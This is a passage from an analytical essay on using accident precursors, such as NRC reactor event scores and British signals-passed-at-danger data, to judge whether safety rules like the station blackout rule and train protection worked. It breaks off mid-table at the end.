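Precursors improve the estimate of an accident's rate by adding data on the steps that lead to it. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several ways of doing this. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has run for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, so the rule of three puts the rate below 30 per 10,000 reactor-years. Suppose core damage requires a loss of outside power followed by a failure of the backup generators. The fleet has lost outside power 30 times, and the generators have failed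 in three of 300 tests. Multiplying 0.03 power losses per reactor-year by a 0.01 chance of generator failure gives a rate of 3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 10. The accident record alone gave an upper limit about three times as high and no lower limit.

That calculation assumes that generators fail as often in a real emergency as in a test. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system's failure probabilities in normal and accident conditions will generally differ. Precursor records can reveal links between failures, but the analyst needs a joint prior to use them, which states how strongly a failure in one system should raise the expected chance of failure in another. Few people have firm views on this before seeing the data.

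In *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) developed a Bayesian estimate of core damage frequency that uses both the successes and the failures of safety systems. They also showed that simply adding up the conditional probabilities of precursors overestimates the accident rate. Double counting can cause this. In the invented fleet, an analyst could score every loss of outside power by the chance that the generators are broken, which adds up to 3 per 10,000 reactor-years. If the generators are broken 1% of the time, the analyst could also score every period when they are broken by the chance of losing outside power during it, which adds another 3 per 10,000. Both sums count the same accidents, so the total is twice the true rate. Multiplying each type of precursor by its probability therefore works only if each route to disaster is counted once. An overestimate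 by a constant factor would cancel out of a rate ratio, but a rule that changes the mix of precursors can also change that factor.

Analysts judging a rule can mistake an assumption in their prior for evidence that the rule works. Suppose they revise their risk model to assume that a new rule halves the rate of large releases, and take their prior from the revised model. With the second of the two priors above, the estimate drops from 0.09 to 0.05 per 10,000 reactor-years before any reactor has run under the rule. To guard against this, analysts can use the same prior for the periods before and after the rule, or publish the estimate with and without the new data so that readers can see how much of the improvement came from events and how much from the model.

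## How the US nuclear regulator scores reactor events

The longest record of scored precursors comes from the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979 on the advice of Lewis's group. Its analysts have scored American reactor events back to 1969, so the record covers the years before and after the Three Mile Island accident and the many rules that followed it. Some researchers take the record as evidence that those rules worked. The strength of that evidence depends on how the analysts score events.

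### From event report to score

American law requires plant operators to file a licensee event report whenever a safety function fails or degrades, or their plant departs from the terms of its licence. The NRC has inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute".

Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. According to Hunter, analysts set aside 141 of them after an initial screening and studied the other 24 in detail. Nine of those were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a diesel generator had failed during a test and the operator had filed no event report.

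Analysts score an event with an event tree, a branching diagram that starts from a disturbance, such as a power cut, and splits at each safety system according to whether the system works. Every path ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. The analyst gives whatever failed in the real event a failure probability of 1 but leaves whatever worked at its ordinary chance of failing, so a plant gets no credit for having been lucky. The conditional core damage probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

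On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, the emergency diesel generators started, and so did the auxiliary feedwater pumps, which help to carry heat away from a reactor after a shutdown. NRC analysts scored the event at 4×10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000. The real model is far more detailed, but two routes with invented probabilities can show how such a score comes about:

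| Route from the loss of power to core damage | Chance of the first failure | Chance of the second | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the diesel generators fail, and staff do not restore power in time | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 in a million |
| The generators run but all the auxiliary feedwater pumps fail, and backup cooling fails too | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 25 | 2 in a million |

Suppose one generator had already been broken when the power went out. The analyst would set it to "failed", and the chance of all the generators failing might rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. The score would then be 22 in a million instead of 4.

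Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were equipment faults rather than disturbances. They lasted for weeks or months while nothing else went wrong. Analysts score a fault by how much it increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a generator is broken for three months at a plant that loses outside power once in 30 years on average. The chance of losing power during those months is 1 in 120. If the broken generator adds 1 in 2,000 to the chance that a power loss ends in core damage, the increase is 1 in 240,000. A fault that lasts twice as long scores twice as high. A hidden fault can therefore score about as high as the real power loss at South Texas.

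According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a fault is a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" if the increase is at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC uses the significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

The threshold for disturbances varies by plant. It is either 1 in a million or the score the plant would get for losing its main feedwater and condenser with no chance of recovery, whichever is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the precursor count, but it also excluded a March 2024 event at Waterford, where a transformer caught fire and cut outside power to one set of safety equipment. That event scored 6 in a million, higher than the one at South Texas, but Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

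To track the whole industry, analysts can add up a year's scores and divide by the reactor-years of operation. Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, cautioned that the sum is not a probability. The 1979 sum was 1.05, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The sum also doesn't show whether a year had many slight events or one or two grave ones. The NRC's current index is similar, but accounts for the full duration of long-lasting faults.

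### The first study and the industry's reply

J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka of Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the first scores in June 1982. They screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969–79, chose 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. Of these, 52 had a score of at least 1 in 1,000. Human error contributed to about 38% of the 52, and the number per plant did not vary noticeably with a plant's age, type or manufacturer.

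Their estimate of core damage frequency, 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years, caused a stir. At that rate, the roughly 70 American reactors of the time would average one accident every three to eight years. WASH-1400 had estimated about 0.05 core melts per thousand reactor-years, though severe damage is a broader category than a melt.

*Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) gave the boards deciding on new reactor licences a summary of the study and told them that it was a contractor's assessment, not the NRC's position. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the work, wrote in his preface that the study's estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

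The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, replied within months that the estimate was about 30 times too high. According to *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), INPO got its lower figure by counting reactor-years up to 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979–82, and by assuming that the repairs made after Three Mile Island and other accidents were already working. Its reviewers also objected that the event trees left out real equipment, that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the failures were irrelevant.

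The extra reactor-years and the later repairs are weak reasons to revise an estimate for the 1970s. Adding reactor-years without counting the events in them lowers the rate regardless of what happened in those years, and repairs made in 1980 could not have reduced the risk in 1975. INPO's arguments about the event trees and the operators were stronger. After considering these and other criticisms, the Oak Ridge team lowered its estimate by about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per thousand.

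Three Mile Island does not settle the argument either. If the original estimate was 30 times too high, the true rate was between 0.06 and 0.15 accidents per thousand reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues count about 860 American reactor-years before 1980, so the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been 5% to 12%, which is unlikely but plausible.

Minogue, then the NRC's head of research, thought the study was most useful for picking out the events that most deserved attention. He considered its list of 52 events "reasonably defensible" and its core damage frequency the least reliable result. He pointed out that the probabilities of later steps in an event tree depend more on calculation and less on observation. Even near the start of the tree, the study had only eight events from which to derive the failure rate of auxiliary feedwater systems.

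### Did the rules made after Three Mile Island work?

The NRC's action plan after the accident required changes at every American reactor. Taylor, then the NRC's top staff official, described the main ones. Plants had to make auxiliary feedwater more reliable, provide emergency power to cool the seals of the main coolant pumps, and improve their control rooms. They also had to write emergency procedures that operators could follow from the symptoms, without first working out what had gone wrong.

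Purple told the licensing boards that the changes required after Three Mile Island and three other events should mitigate about 85% of the risk in the first study. The 14-fold drop in the estimate for 1980–81 seemed to confirm this. Using a much longer record, Wheatley and colleagues find a fall of two orders of magnitude after the accident, which they attribute to the retrofits and learning that came from the action plan.

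Much of that fall, however, occurred because the Three Mile Island accident, with its score of 1, dropped out of the figures. Cottrell attributed about half of the first estimate to the accident. The figures from Wheatley and colleagues give nearly the same share, 53%, since Three Mile Island adds 1 expected accident and the other precursors before 1980 add about 0.87.

| Core damage frequency per thousand reactor-years, from Wheatley and colleagues' figures | Before 1980 | From 1980 | Fall |
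|---|---|---|---|
| With Three Mile Island | 2.2 | 0.06 | 36-fold |
| Without Three Mile Island | 1.0 | 0.06 | 17-fold |

Neither fall is as large as a factor of 100, though comparing with only the most recent years could give a larger one. There is a good case for using the smaller figure, because an accident that prompts a rule is always counted in the "before" period. Wheatley and colleagues themselves object to the score of 1, because the same circumstances would not damage a core every time. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the core survived.

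A 17-fold fall is still large, but it depends on very few events. According to Taylor, a fire at Browns Ferry makes up 93% of the 1975 total, and a loss of feedwater at Rancho Seco in California makes up 86% of the 1978 total. American reactors have had nothing as dangerous since. Only a fifth of the reactor-years in Wheatley and colleagues' record came before 1980, so if the danger had never changed, the chance of both events falling before 1980 would be 1 in 25. That is moderate evidence of improvement, though a little weaker than it looks, because these two events were chosen in hindsight.

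The drop in 1980–81 is weaker evidence because it came so early. Sattison calls those years a transitional period, when the NRC had ordered many changes but plants were still making them. Even without those changes, the estimate would have fallen sharply if the industry had gone two years without another event as serious as Browns Ferry. Three events on that scale had occurred in the previous 11 years, which suggests that the chance of two years without one was roughly 40% to 60%, depending on how one adjusts for the growing number of reactors.

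A better test is to count only the serious precursors, those with a score of at least 1 in 1,000, and to count each as one event. The first study found 52, almost five a year. Minogue reports eight in a draft covering 1980–81, or four a year. Sattison's tables show only eight in the 14 years from 1984 to 1997, even though the fleet was larger. Chance cannot explain a fall of that size. The timing also roughly fits the action plan, since the fall came after plants had started to make the changes.

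It is still unclear whether the early and later scores are comparable. If the early ones were many times too high, as INPO claimed, a large share of the 52 would drop below 1 in 1,000 and much of the improvement would disappear. This is awkward for defenders of nuclear safety, because if the reactors of the 1970s were less dangerous than the scores suggest, the later rules can have achieved less.

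Changes in method seem to have lowered the scores. Analysts found about 30 precursors a year at or above 1 in a million between 1987 and 1992, but only 16 in 1993 and nine in 1994. Starting with the 1992 events, they gave plants credit for newly added backup equipment and procedures, and let operators review the analyses before publication. For the 1994 events, they switched to new models with much more detail about individual plants. Some of the credit was no doubt deserved, since the backups were real, but readers can't tell from the yearly reports how much of the drop came from safer plants and how much from more generous scoring.

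The models will keep changing, since improving them is one of the programme's aims, according to an NRC description. Analysts had about 8,200 reports to screen for 1980–81 but only 165 for 2024, partly because reporting requirements had narrowed. These changes are why Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the reports.

One remedy would be to rescore the old events with a single model. NRC staff had done this for some early events by 1992, and Taylor expected the new scores not to change the main features of the trend. He also argued that changes in reporting and modelling probably did not explain the absence of very dangerous events in the 1980s. Wheatley and colleagues propose rescoring more than a hundred precursors from several countries with simplified models, which would make the scores more consistent but somewhat less accurate for each plant.

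Taylor noticed that the less serious precursors kept occurring at a fairly constant rate. The action plan could have produced this pattern by making faults less likely to escalate, without making them rarer. NRC staff thought auxiliary feedwater had become 5 to 100 times more reliable. That change alone would lower the score of every event that depended on auxiliary feedwater, whether analysts had measured the new reliability or only assumed it.

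Even perfect scores could not separate the effect of the rules from the effects of other changes. INPO was also inspecting plants and pressing them to reduce unplanned shutdowns, and the automatic ones fell to about 1.6 per reactor in 1990. Because the action plan covered the whole country, no American reactors could serve as a comparison group. Reactors abroad provide a limited comparison. Wheatley and colleagues attribute a large fall in estimated risk at Switzerland's Beznau plant, which is outside the NRC's authority, to half a billion dollars' worth of bunkered safety systems.

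Taylor believed that stricter oversight was a major reason for the improvement, but he conceded that a causal relationship was impossible to prove and wrote that the shares due to the NRC, INPO and the individual companies "cannot be measured". American reactors very probably became safer in the 1980s. Several of the required changes dealt directly with the failures behind the worst events, so the action plan probably helped, but the precursor record can't be used to calculate how much.

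### Does a low count show that oversight works?

Writing for the NRC, Hunter similarly takes the lack of rising trends among the 74 precursors of 2015–2024 as a sign that the agency's oversight remains effective. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026, so the official ten-year window has since moved forward by a year.

Low statistical power is one weakness of this inference. A more basic one is that we would also expect a flat trend if oversight made no difference and nothing else changed. To credit oversight, the NRC would need some evidence of what would have happened with less of it.

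The precursor count also depends partly on how much the NRC inspects. Inspection findings supplied 51% of the precursors in the latest decade, down from 69% in the ten years to 2016. If the NRC inspected less, it would probably find fewer faults, and the count could fall without the plants becoming safer. This may soon matter because Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to revise reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks", and NRC staff have planned changes in response.

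The precursor programme has a partial safeguard, because its analysts can also score events themselves. When a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC first treated it as an inspection finding, then decided that the operator's performance had not been deficient. The precursor analysts still scored the failure, at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, and counted it as two precursors.

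Diesel generators are the most worrying part of the recent record. There were 16 diesel generator precursors in 2022–2024, the same number as in 1990–1992, when more reactors were running, so the rate per reactor is now higher. The 16 came from at most 14 separate failures, because one failure at Sequoyah and one at Susquehanna each counted as two precursors.

Equipment data are more reassuring. Idaho National Laboratory found no significant ten-year trend in the chance that reactors' emergency power systems fail to start, and a significant fall in another measure of their unreliability. Both records could be right, because a precursor score depends on how long a fault goes unrepaired as well as on how often faults occur. Several of the diesel-related faults of 2024 had lasted between three and nine months. If plants took longer to notice faults, generators could produce more precursors even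 if they failed no more often than before.

Some plants have been slow to deal with problems. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) lists five reactors that the NRC placed under additional oversight. Hope Creek in New Jersey was one because its operator had not properly identified and corrected a water leak into a generator's lubricating oil. Another was South Texas Unit 2, where poor maintenance instructions had led to several component failures. The South Texas site had one precursor before 2024 and three more that year.

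An audit can test oversight more directly than a trend can, because auditors look at what inspectors do. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Operating Experience* concluded that the agency uses operating experience effectively when it inspects diesel generators, and recommended updating the guidance and assessing the programme. Its conclusion gives some support to Hunter's view, though good inspection practice doesn't guarantee fewer failures.

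The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has been much more critical. Its report *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010* examined 14 events that led the NRC to send special inspection teams. The group called them near misses and argued that many happened because plant owners, and often the NRC itself, had tolerated known safety problems.

Most precursors look less alarming on the NRC's own scale. Nine of the ten in 2024 fell into the lowest band, below 1 in 100,000, which the agency describes as "low to moderate" significance. If a near miss is an accident with one event missing, the power loss at South Texas was not a near miss, and the group's label can exaggerate the danger. But a low score does not refute the complaint about tolerated problems, and Hunter's findings partly support that complaint. Where inspection findings had a large effect on risk, the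 most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective-action programmes, which are supposed to fix faults the plant already knows about.

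## Checking a rule against its own forecast: the US station blackout rule

The NRC has also tried judging a rule without relying on precursor trends. When it adopted the station blackout rule in 1988, its staff quantified the effects they expected. About a decade later, they compared those forecasts with what had happened.

### What the rule required

Much of the equipment that cools a reactor after a shutdown runs on alternating current. A station blackout occurs when neither the grid nor the plant's own diesel generators can supply that current. Operators then rely on equipment such as steam-driven pumps, which need only batteries for control. Analysts usually assume that these pumps fail when the batteries run out.

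*Dark and Dangerous* (Lochbaum, 2015), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes more than a decade of resistance to the rule. The industry argued that a plant was extremely unlikely to lose the grid and its own generators at the same time.

The rule requires every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a set time and then recover. The time depends on how many backup generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses outside power and how long restoring that power would probably take. Every plant settled on four or eight hours. Plants also had to write blackout procedures and train their staff, and they committed to a reliability target of 95% or 97.5% for each diesel generator. Some needed new equipment.

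### The forecast and the outcome

Most of the forecasts came from Rubin's *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* (1988). The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) compares these and other stated expectations with the results, and treats the rule as effective if the results match. In the main comparisons below, a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over a whole population.

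| Measure | Before the rule | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout core damage frequency, average per 100,000 reactor-years | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reactors with average diesel reliability below 95% | 11 of 78 | None, if every generator met its target | 3 of 102 |
| Reactors with blackout procedures and training | – | 100 | 108 |
| Reactors modified | – | 39 | 72 |
| Total cost | – | $61.5 million | $237 million, or $187 million after savings |
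| Person-rem avoided per $1 million | – | 2,400 (range 700 to 5,000) | 954 |

The most vulnerable reactors seemed to improve the most. Before the rule, 23 reactors had an estimated blackout core damage frequency of at least 5 per 100,000 reactor-years. The staff expected five reactors to remain at that level after the rule, but found only one. The NRC concluded that the rule was effective and its cost reasonable.

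The cost was three to four times the forecast, depending on whether one subtracts the savings. Most of the overrun came from 19 extra power supplies that the staff had not expected plants to buy. The NRC estimated their cost at $174 million, largely by assuming that the others cost about as much as a $9 million generator at Davis-Besse. Owners had a second reason to buy them, since a plant with an extra generator could get permission to take its safety generators out of service for longer while the reactor was running.

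The last row shows the rule meeting its cost-effectiveness forecast, but that result depends on the method used. An earlier NRC estimate, made with a different method, was only about 211 person-rem avoided per $1 million, well below the bottom of the forecast range. The staff thought that figure was too pessimistic because it left out some economic benefits and was skewed by a few very expensive plants.

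### What engineers could observe

The firmest results are those that people could count, such as new generators and written procedures. The new equipment was also put to use in August 1992, when Hurricane Andrew cut off outside power to the Turkey Point plant in Florida for about six and a half days. Water damage put five spare generators out of use, and one of the two original safety generators stopped for two and a half hours. The plant had added two more because of the rule. Without them, the other original generator would have faced a load 19% above its rating and would probably have failed.

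Other events showed that installed equipment may not work in a blackout. At Indian Point 2 in 1998, tests revealed that two backup gas turbines could not connect to a circuit without power, which was their purpose. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts in 1997, the blackout generator failed to start six hours into a partial loss of power because its support systems had been without power throughout. A count of modified reactors would include both kinds of equipment as successes.

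The share of reactors with diesel generator reliability below 95% fell from 14% to 3%. The drop is hard to attribute to chance, but a change in method could explain at least some of it. The first figure came from a 1986 survey, and the second came from a laboratory study that used an empirical Bayes method, which pulls low scores up towards the industry average. This would leave fewer reactors below 95% even if no generator had improved.

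The diesels' average reliability may hardly have changed in the rule's first decade. NRC staff had put it at 98% or better before the rule. The laboratory found about 98% afterwards, with no trend between 1987 and 1998. The rule could still have helped the worst performers, since only 11 of the 78 reactors surveyed beforehand had a formal programme to keep their diesels reliable.

Those averages leave out downtime for maintenance, which matters as much as breakdowns because a generator can't start while it is being serviced. The rule's guidance assumed that generators would be out of service about 0.7% of the time. When the laboratory included actual downtime while reactors were running, average reliability in the group with the 95% target fell from 98.5% to 95.4%. The NRC warned that downtime of around 4% could cancel the rule's benefit at some plants. The extra generators may have contributed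 to the problem. North Anna used its new one to extend the permitted outage for its safety generators from three days to 14.

It is unclear whether the table's figure of 3 of 102 counts downtime, because the evaluation says in one place that it does and in another that it doesn't. If it doesn't, more than three reactors were below 95% once downtime is counted.

Routine tests could also overstate the generators' reliability. At two of the three reactors with generator reliability below 95%, the owners' records of recent tests and starts showed reliability of at least 99%. The laboratory's figures, which came from tests and real events that resembled an emergency, were five to seven percentage points lower.

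### What analysts calculated

The core damage figures can't be checked against accidents. Even at the rate estimated before the rule, 108 reactors together would average one core damage accident from a blackout every 220 years.

The "before" figure is Rubin's estimate, and the "after" figure comes from risk models that plant owners submitted between 1991 and 1994. If an analyst adds a generator to a risk model and assumes that it works 95% of the time, the estimated risk falls, whether or not the real generator would start. The forecast relied on the same kind of assumption, so the lower figure isn't independent evidence that the forecast was right. The estimate of radiation dose avoided has the same weakness, since it exceeded its forecast by almost exactly the same proportion as the reduction in core damage frequency did.

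Some of the "after" models may not describe conditions after the rule. An earlier NRC review found that the models for 56 reactors addressed the rule's effects, but for 51 the effect was unknown, uncredited or assumed to be zero.

Observed power losses provide a partial check on the models. The models for eight reactors used rates of outside power loss below those observed, by factors of 2 to 39. Most of the gaps were twofold or threefold and rested on a few events, so luck could explain some of them. It can't explain the gap at Ginna in New York, which had lost power four times in about 29 years, while the rate in its model was equivalent to one loss in nearly 300 years. If the rest of Ginna's model is right, using the observed rate would raise its estimated frequency of core damage from blackouts from 0.1 to about 4 per 100,000 reactor-years. Other models were too cautious, including Pilgrim's,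 which used four times the observed rate of power loss.

A comparison within one model is more informative because the analyst can change one feature and hold the rest constant. At Arkansas Nuclear One's second reactor, adding a generator reduced the estimated core damage frequency from all causes by 43% to 47%. The NRC considered such results strong evidence for the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists, commenting on a draft, called them "absolutely meaningless" because analysts can easily alter the inputs, though it fully agreed that the rule had made plants safer. INPO wanted the specific core damage figures removed because they were only approximations. The NRC kept them and added a caution, but the evidence that risk fell is much stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

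A forecast also covers only the accidents that the analysts considered. In March 1990, a reactor at Vogtle in Georgia lost outside power during refuelling, while one of its two diesel generators was disassembled. The other shut down after 70 seconds because of a faulty temperature sensor, which according to Lochbaum had failed 69 times in five years. Workers took more than half an hour to restore cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that blackout procedures at another plant, Haddam Neck, assumed that the reactor was at full power and could make matters worse if it was not. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered further protection against blackouts. Lochbaum takes this as proof that the 1988 rule was a halfway measure, though the rule could still have met its own forecast.

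### The rule on reactors that fail to shut down

The NRC applied the same method to a 1984 rule on *anticipated transients without scram*, in which a fairly routine disturbance requires an automatic shutdown and the shutdown system fails. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) reports that all four reactor types met the risk goal of no more than one serious failure of this kind per 100,000 reactor-years. The rule also cost less than expected, mainly because the new equipment caused fewer false shutdowns.

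The observed part of the forecast was stronger here. Automatic shutdowns fell from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 onward, so the shutdown system had only an eighth as many occasions to fail. Shutdowns were common enough that chance played little part in the fall. It is less clear that the rule caused it, because the Commission had recommended fewer automatic shutdowns without requiring them, and INPO was pressing for the same thing.

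The reliability of the shutdown system itself remained uncertain. The system had not failed completely since 1984, and estimates of its chance of failing ranged from about 2 to 57 in a million. By the rule of three, confirming even the highest estimate would take about 53,000 automatic shutdowns without a failure. A hundred reactors with 0.5 shutdowns a year each would need over 1,000 years to reach that number. By making shutdowns rarer, the industry reduced the risk but also gathered evidence about the system more slowly.

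### The 2005 estimate

In August 2003, a grid failure cut off outside power to nine American reactors, and the NRC decided to re-estimate blackout risk. The NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) puts the average risk at 0.3 per 100,000 reactor-years of operation, less than a third of the earlier "after" figure. It attributes the fall to plant changes, better equipment performance and improved models.

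To find out which inputs mattered, the analysts put older data into the new model. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 1.12 with the diesel and power-loss data from a 1988 NRC study, but only to 0.35 with the old power-loss data and current diesel data. Better diesels therefore explain most of the difference. Power losses had become rarer but lasted longer, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

This is better evidence than a comparison between two unrelated models, but it doesn't isolate the rule's effect. When the analysts used diesel data from a 1994 study and power-loss data up to 1996, the estimate was still 0.90. Most of the improvement in diesels therefore seems to have come well after 1988, during a period when a separate NRC maintenance rule also applied to them. The newer diesel data also came mainly from tests, and the few real emergencies on record suggest that diesels perform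 worse in actual use. In the model, blackout risk nearly triples if diesels become twice as unreliable, which is one reason to take the recent diesel generator precursors seriously.

The 2005 study also casts doubt on the original baseline. It gives the average from the 1988 study as 1.0 per 100,000, while Rubin's 1988 analysis used a baseline of 4.2. The two figures may not average the same things, but the gap between them is as large as the entire reduction in the 2003 evaluation. With the lower figure as the baseline, there would be no reduction.

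### Writing down numerical objectives

The NRC concluded that new regulations, or the documents issued with them, should state quantitative objectives so that someone can evaluate the rules later. In *Draft Report, "Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule"* (2000), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that the staff could check the reduction in risk "only because the Commission established expectations" when it issued the rule. Officials who commit to numbers in advance, as legislators could for AI laws, have less freedom to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

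A numerical target needs an exact definition to be useful. Of the 44 reactors with a 97.5% target for diesel reliability, about 36 met it if downtime was not counted, but only eight if it was. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that NRC documents gave inconsistent instructions on whether to count downtime, and that some owners also left out failures of supporting equipment.

Regulators also have to be able to check the objective in a reasonable time. Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 60 starts in a row without a failure, and the Electric Power Research Institute pointed out that a generator may have to start only once a month. The industry therefore used warning levels, one of which was eight failures in 100 starts, so a generator could fail 7% of the time without reaching it. The institute defended the levels because stricter ones would produce many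 costly false alarms, but the NRC stopped accepting them as proof that a generator met its target.

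## Red signals passed by trains and Britain's train protection rule

Britain's railway is one of the few industries where researchers can check a safety rule against both precursors and disasters. Analysts have scored every signal passed at danger (SPAD) since 2001, and fatal collisions used to be common enough to count. The rule, the Railway Safety Regulations 1999, required the industry to install the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS).

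### How the equipment stops a train

TPWS uses pairs of transmitter loops between the rails, which are active only while the signal is red. One pair lies at the signal and triggers the emergency brakes on any train that passes it at red (a SPAD). Many signals have another pair on the approach, which works as a speed trap. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second loop before the time is up, the brakes come on. In round figures, loops 18 metres apart and a one-second timer would catch any train going faster than 18 metres per second, or about 40 mph.

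The speed trap is necessary because fast trains need a long distance to stop. The designers assumed that a train braking in an emergency slows at 12% of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 1.2 metres per second per second. At that rate, a train that starts braking at the signal will stop within the usual 183-metre overlap only if it is travelling at less than about 46 mph. The Elstow train passed its signal at 58 mph, and a train braking from that speed would need about 285 metres.

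Many trains on the fastest routes have weaker brakes than the designers assumed. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), adapting every existing junction signal to those trains would cost about ten times the value of the benefit.

ORR says that train protection reduces the risk from SPADs but doesn't prevent them, which is nearly right. The loops at the signal act only once a train has passed it, so they can't reduce the number of SPADs. The speed trap can stop a fast train before it reaches the signal, and the Train Protection Strategy Group expected that adapting it to weaker brakes would prevent some SPADs. But most SPADs are small misjudgements or happen at low speed, and slow trains don't trigger the speed trap. TPWS therefore resembles Rule B in the earlier example, which didn't change the number of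 precursors but made each one less dangerous.

### From a rejected plan to 13,000 signals

In 1994 British Rail decided that automatic train protection (ATP), which supervises a train's speed continuously, cost too much to fit across the whole network. Railtrack, which took over the tracks, looked for something cheaper and began trials of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) in 1997. The government made the regulations requiring train protection in August 1999. Two months later, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express at a combined speed of 209 km/h, killing 31 people. The industry then sped up the installation of TPWS and finished it during 2003.

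The regulations required TPWS at signals protecting junctions, at station buffer stops and at some sharp reductions in speed limit. Planners had expected to equip about 20% of signals. Under pressure to do more, they equipped around 13,000, or 42%. The whole programme cost about £560 million. Most of the 17,000 to 18,000 signals they left out were *plain-line* signals, which keep apart trains following each other on the same track.

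A joint inquiry after Ladbroke Grove expected full ATP to replace TPWS within ten years, but ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling* says the railway will need TPWS for many more years.

### Counting SPADs and scoring them

The year to September 2012 had 238 SPADs, the fewest on record at the time. ORR's *Rail safety* (2025) gives 203 for 2020–21, during the pandemic, and 305 for 2024–25, 18 more than the year before. Chance alone could easily produce a rise of 18. Under the Poisson model, the rise from 238 to 305 is nearly three standard deviations, though starting from a record low exaggerates it. ORR reports that the number of high-risk events has nevertheless stayed relatively stable.

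The industry's *SPAD risk ranking* gives a better picture than the count alone, which might suggest that TPWS was wearing out. Since March 2001, analysts have given every SPAD a score from 0 to 28. They consider how likely the train was to reach a point where it could hit something, given how far it ran past the signal, and how bad the accident would have been, given the speeds, the type of carriages and the number of passengers. Events scoring above 20 are the most dangerous, and those scoring up to 15 carry little or no risk.

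The score depends on the actual overrun, so a train that TPWS stops early gets a low score. The total can therefore fall as soon as the equipment starts working, even if no one has revised the conditional probabilities.

ORR reports that SPAD risk fell by around 80% between March 2001 and September 2006. The Train Protection Strategy Group estimated the risk at 53% of its September 2006 level in December 2009 and 61% in December 2014. Together, these figures imply that the risk in 2014 was about 12% of its early 2001 level. SPADs per million train-miles fell by only 25% over the decade to 2014.

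ORR also cites estimates that mainline SPAD risk fell by around 85% after TPWS arrived. That is consistent with the overall fall, but it overstates the effect of TPWS alone. ORR credits the 80% fall to TPWS together with other changes, including better management of human error and the withdrawal of *Mark 1* carriages, a 1950s design that protected passengers poorly in a crash. The risk score takes carriage type into account, so replacing the old trains lowered the score for an otherwise identical SPAD.

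RSSB's Precursor Indicator Model compares SPADs with other causes of train accidents. It sorts precursors into six groups, such as infrastructure failures and public behaviour, and multiplies the frequency of each precursor by the average harm of the accidents it can cause. SPADs' share of total train accident risk fell markedly between January 1999 and January 2006, and the Train Protection Strategy Group saw no resurgence by 2015. Data and modelling improved in April 2010, so the groups' trends before and after that date are not comparable. The average harm comes from a separate industry model, so the indicator can reflect the benefit of TPWS only as well as that model does.

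### Counting approaches to red signals

Train-kilometres are a crude measure of exposure to SPADs, because a driver can't pass a red signal on a journey where every signal is green. A better measure is the number of times trains approach a red signal, which RSSB's Red Aspect Approaches to Signals tool estimates.

The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Suppose that trains approach red signals ten million times a year and drivers pass 300 of them, or about one in 33,000. If a busier timetable raises approaches by 20% and drivers are as careful as before, there will be 360 signals passed at danger (SPADs). If the distance travelled rises by only 5%, SPADs per train-kilometre will rise by 14%, and a regulator using that rate would wrongly suspect the drivers.

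The better measure, the rate of error per red signal approached, doesn't show how often trains approach red signals. Passengers face more danger if trains meet more of them, even if drivers respond to each one equally well. To estimate the risk of a collision, a regulator needs both the number of approaches and the rate of error.

### Testing the rule against fatal collisions

Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, lists all 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to 2019, apart from those that began with a train hitting a road vehicle. He classifies each by whether ATP would have prevented it. He also separates SPADs at conflict points, where another train's route crosses or joins, from plain-line SPADs. The table below groups his five-year periods.

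| Fatal accidents | 1967–1986 | 1987–2001 | 2002–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADs at conflict points | 8 | 7 | 0 |
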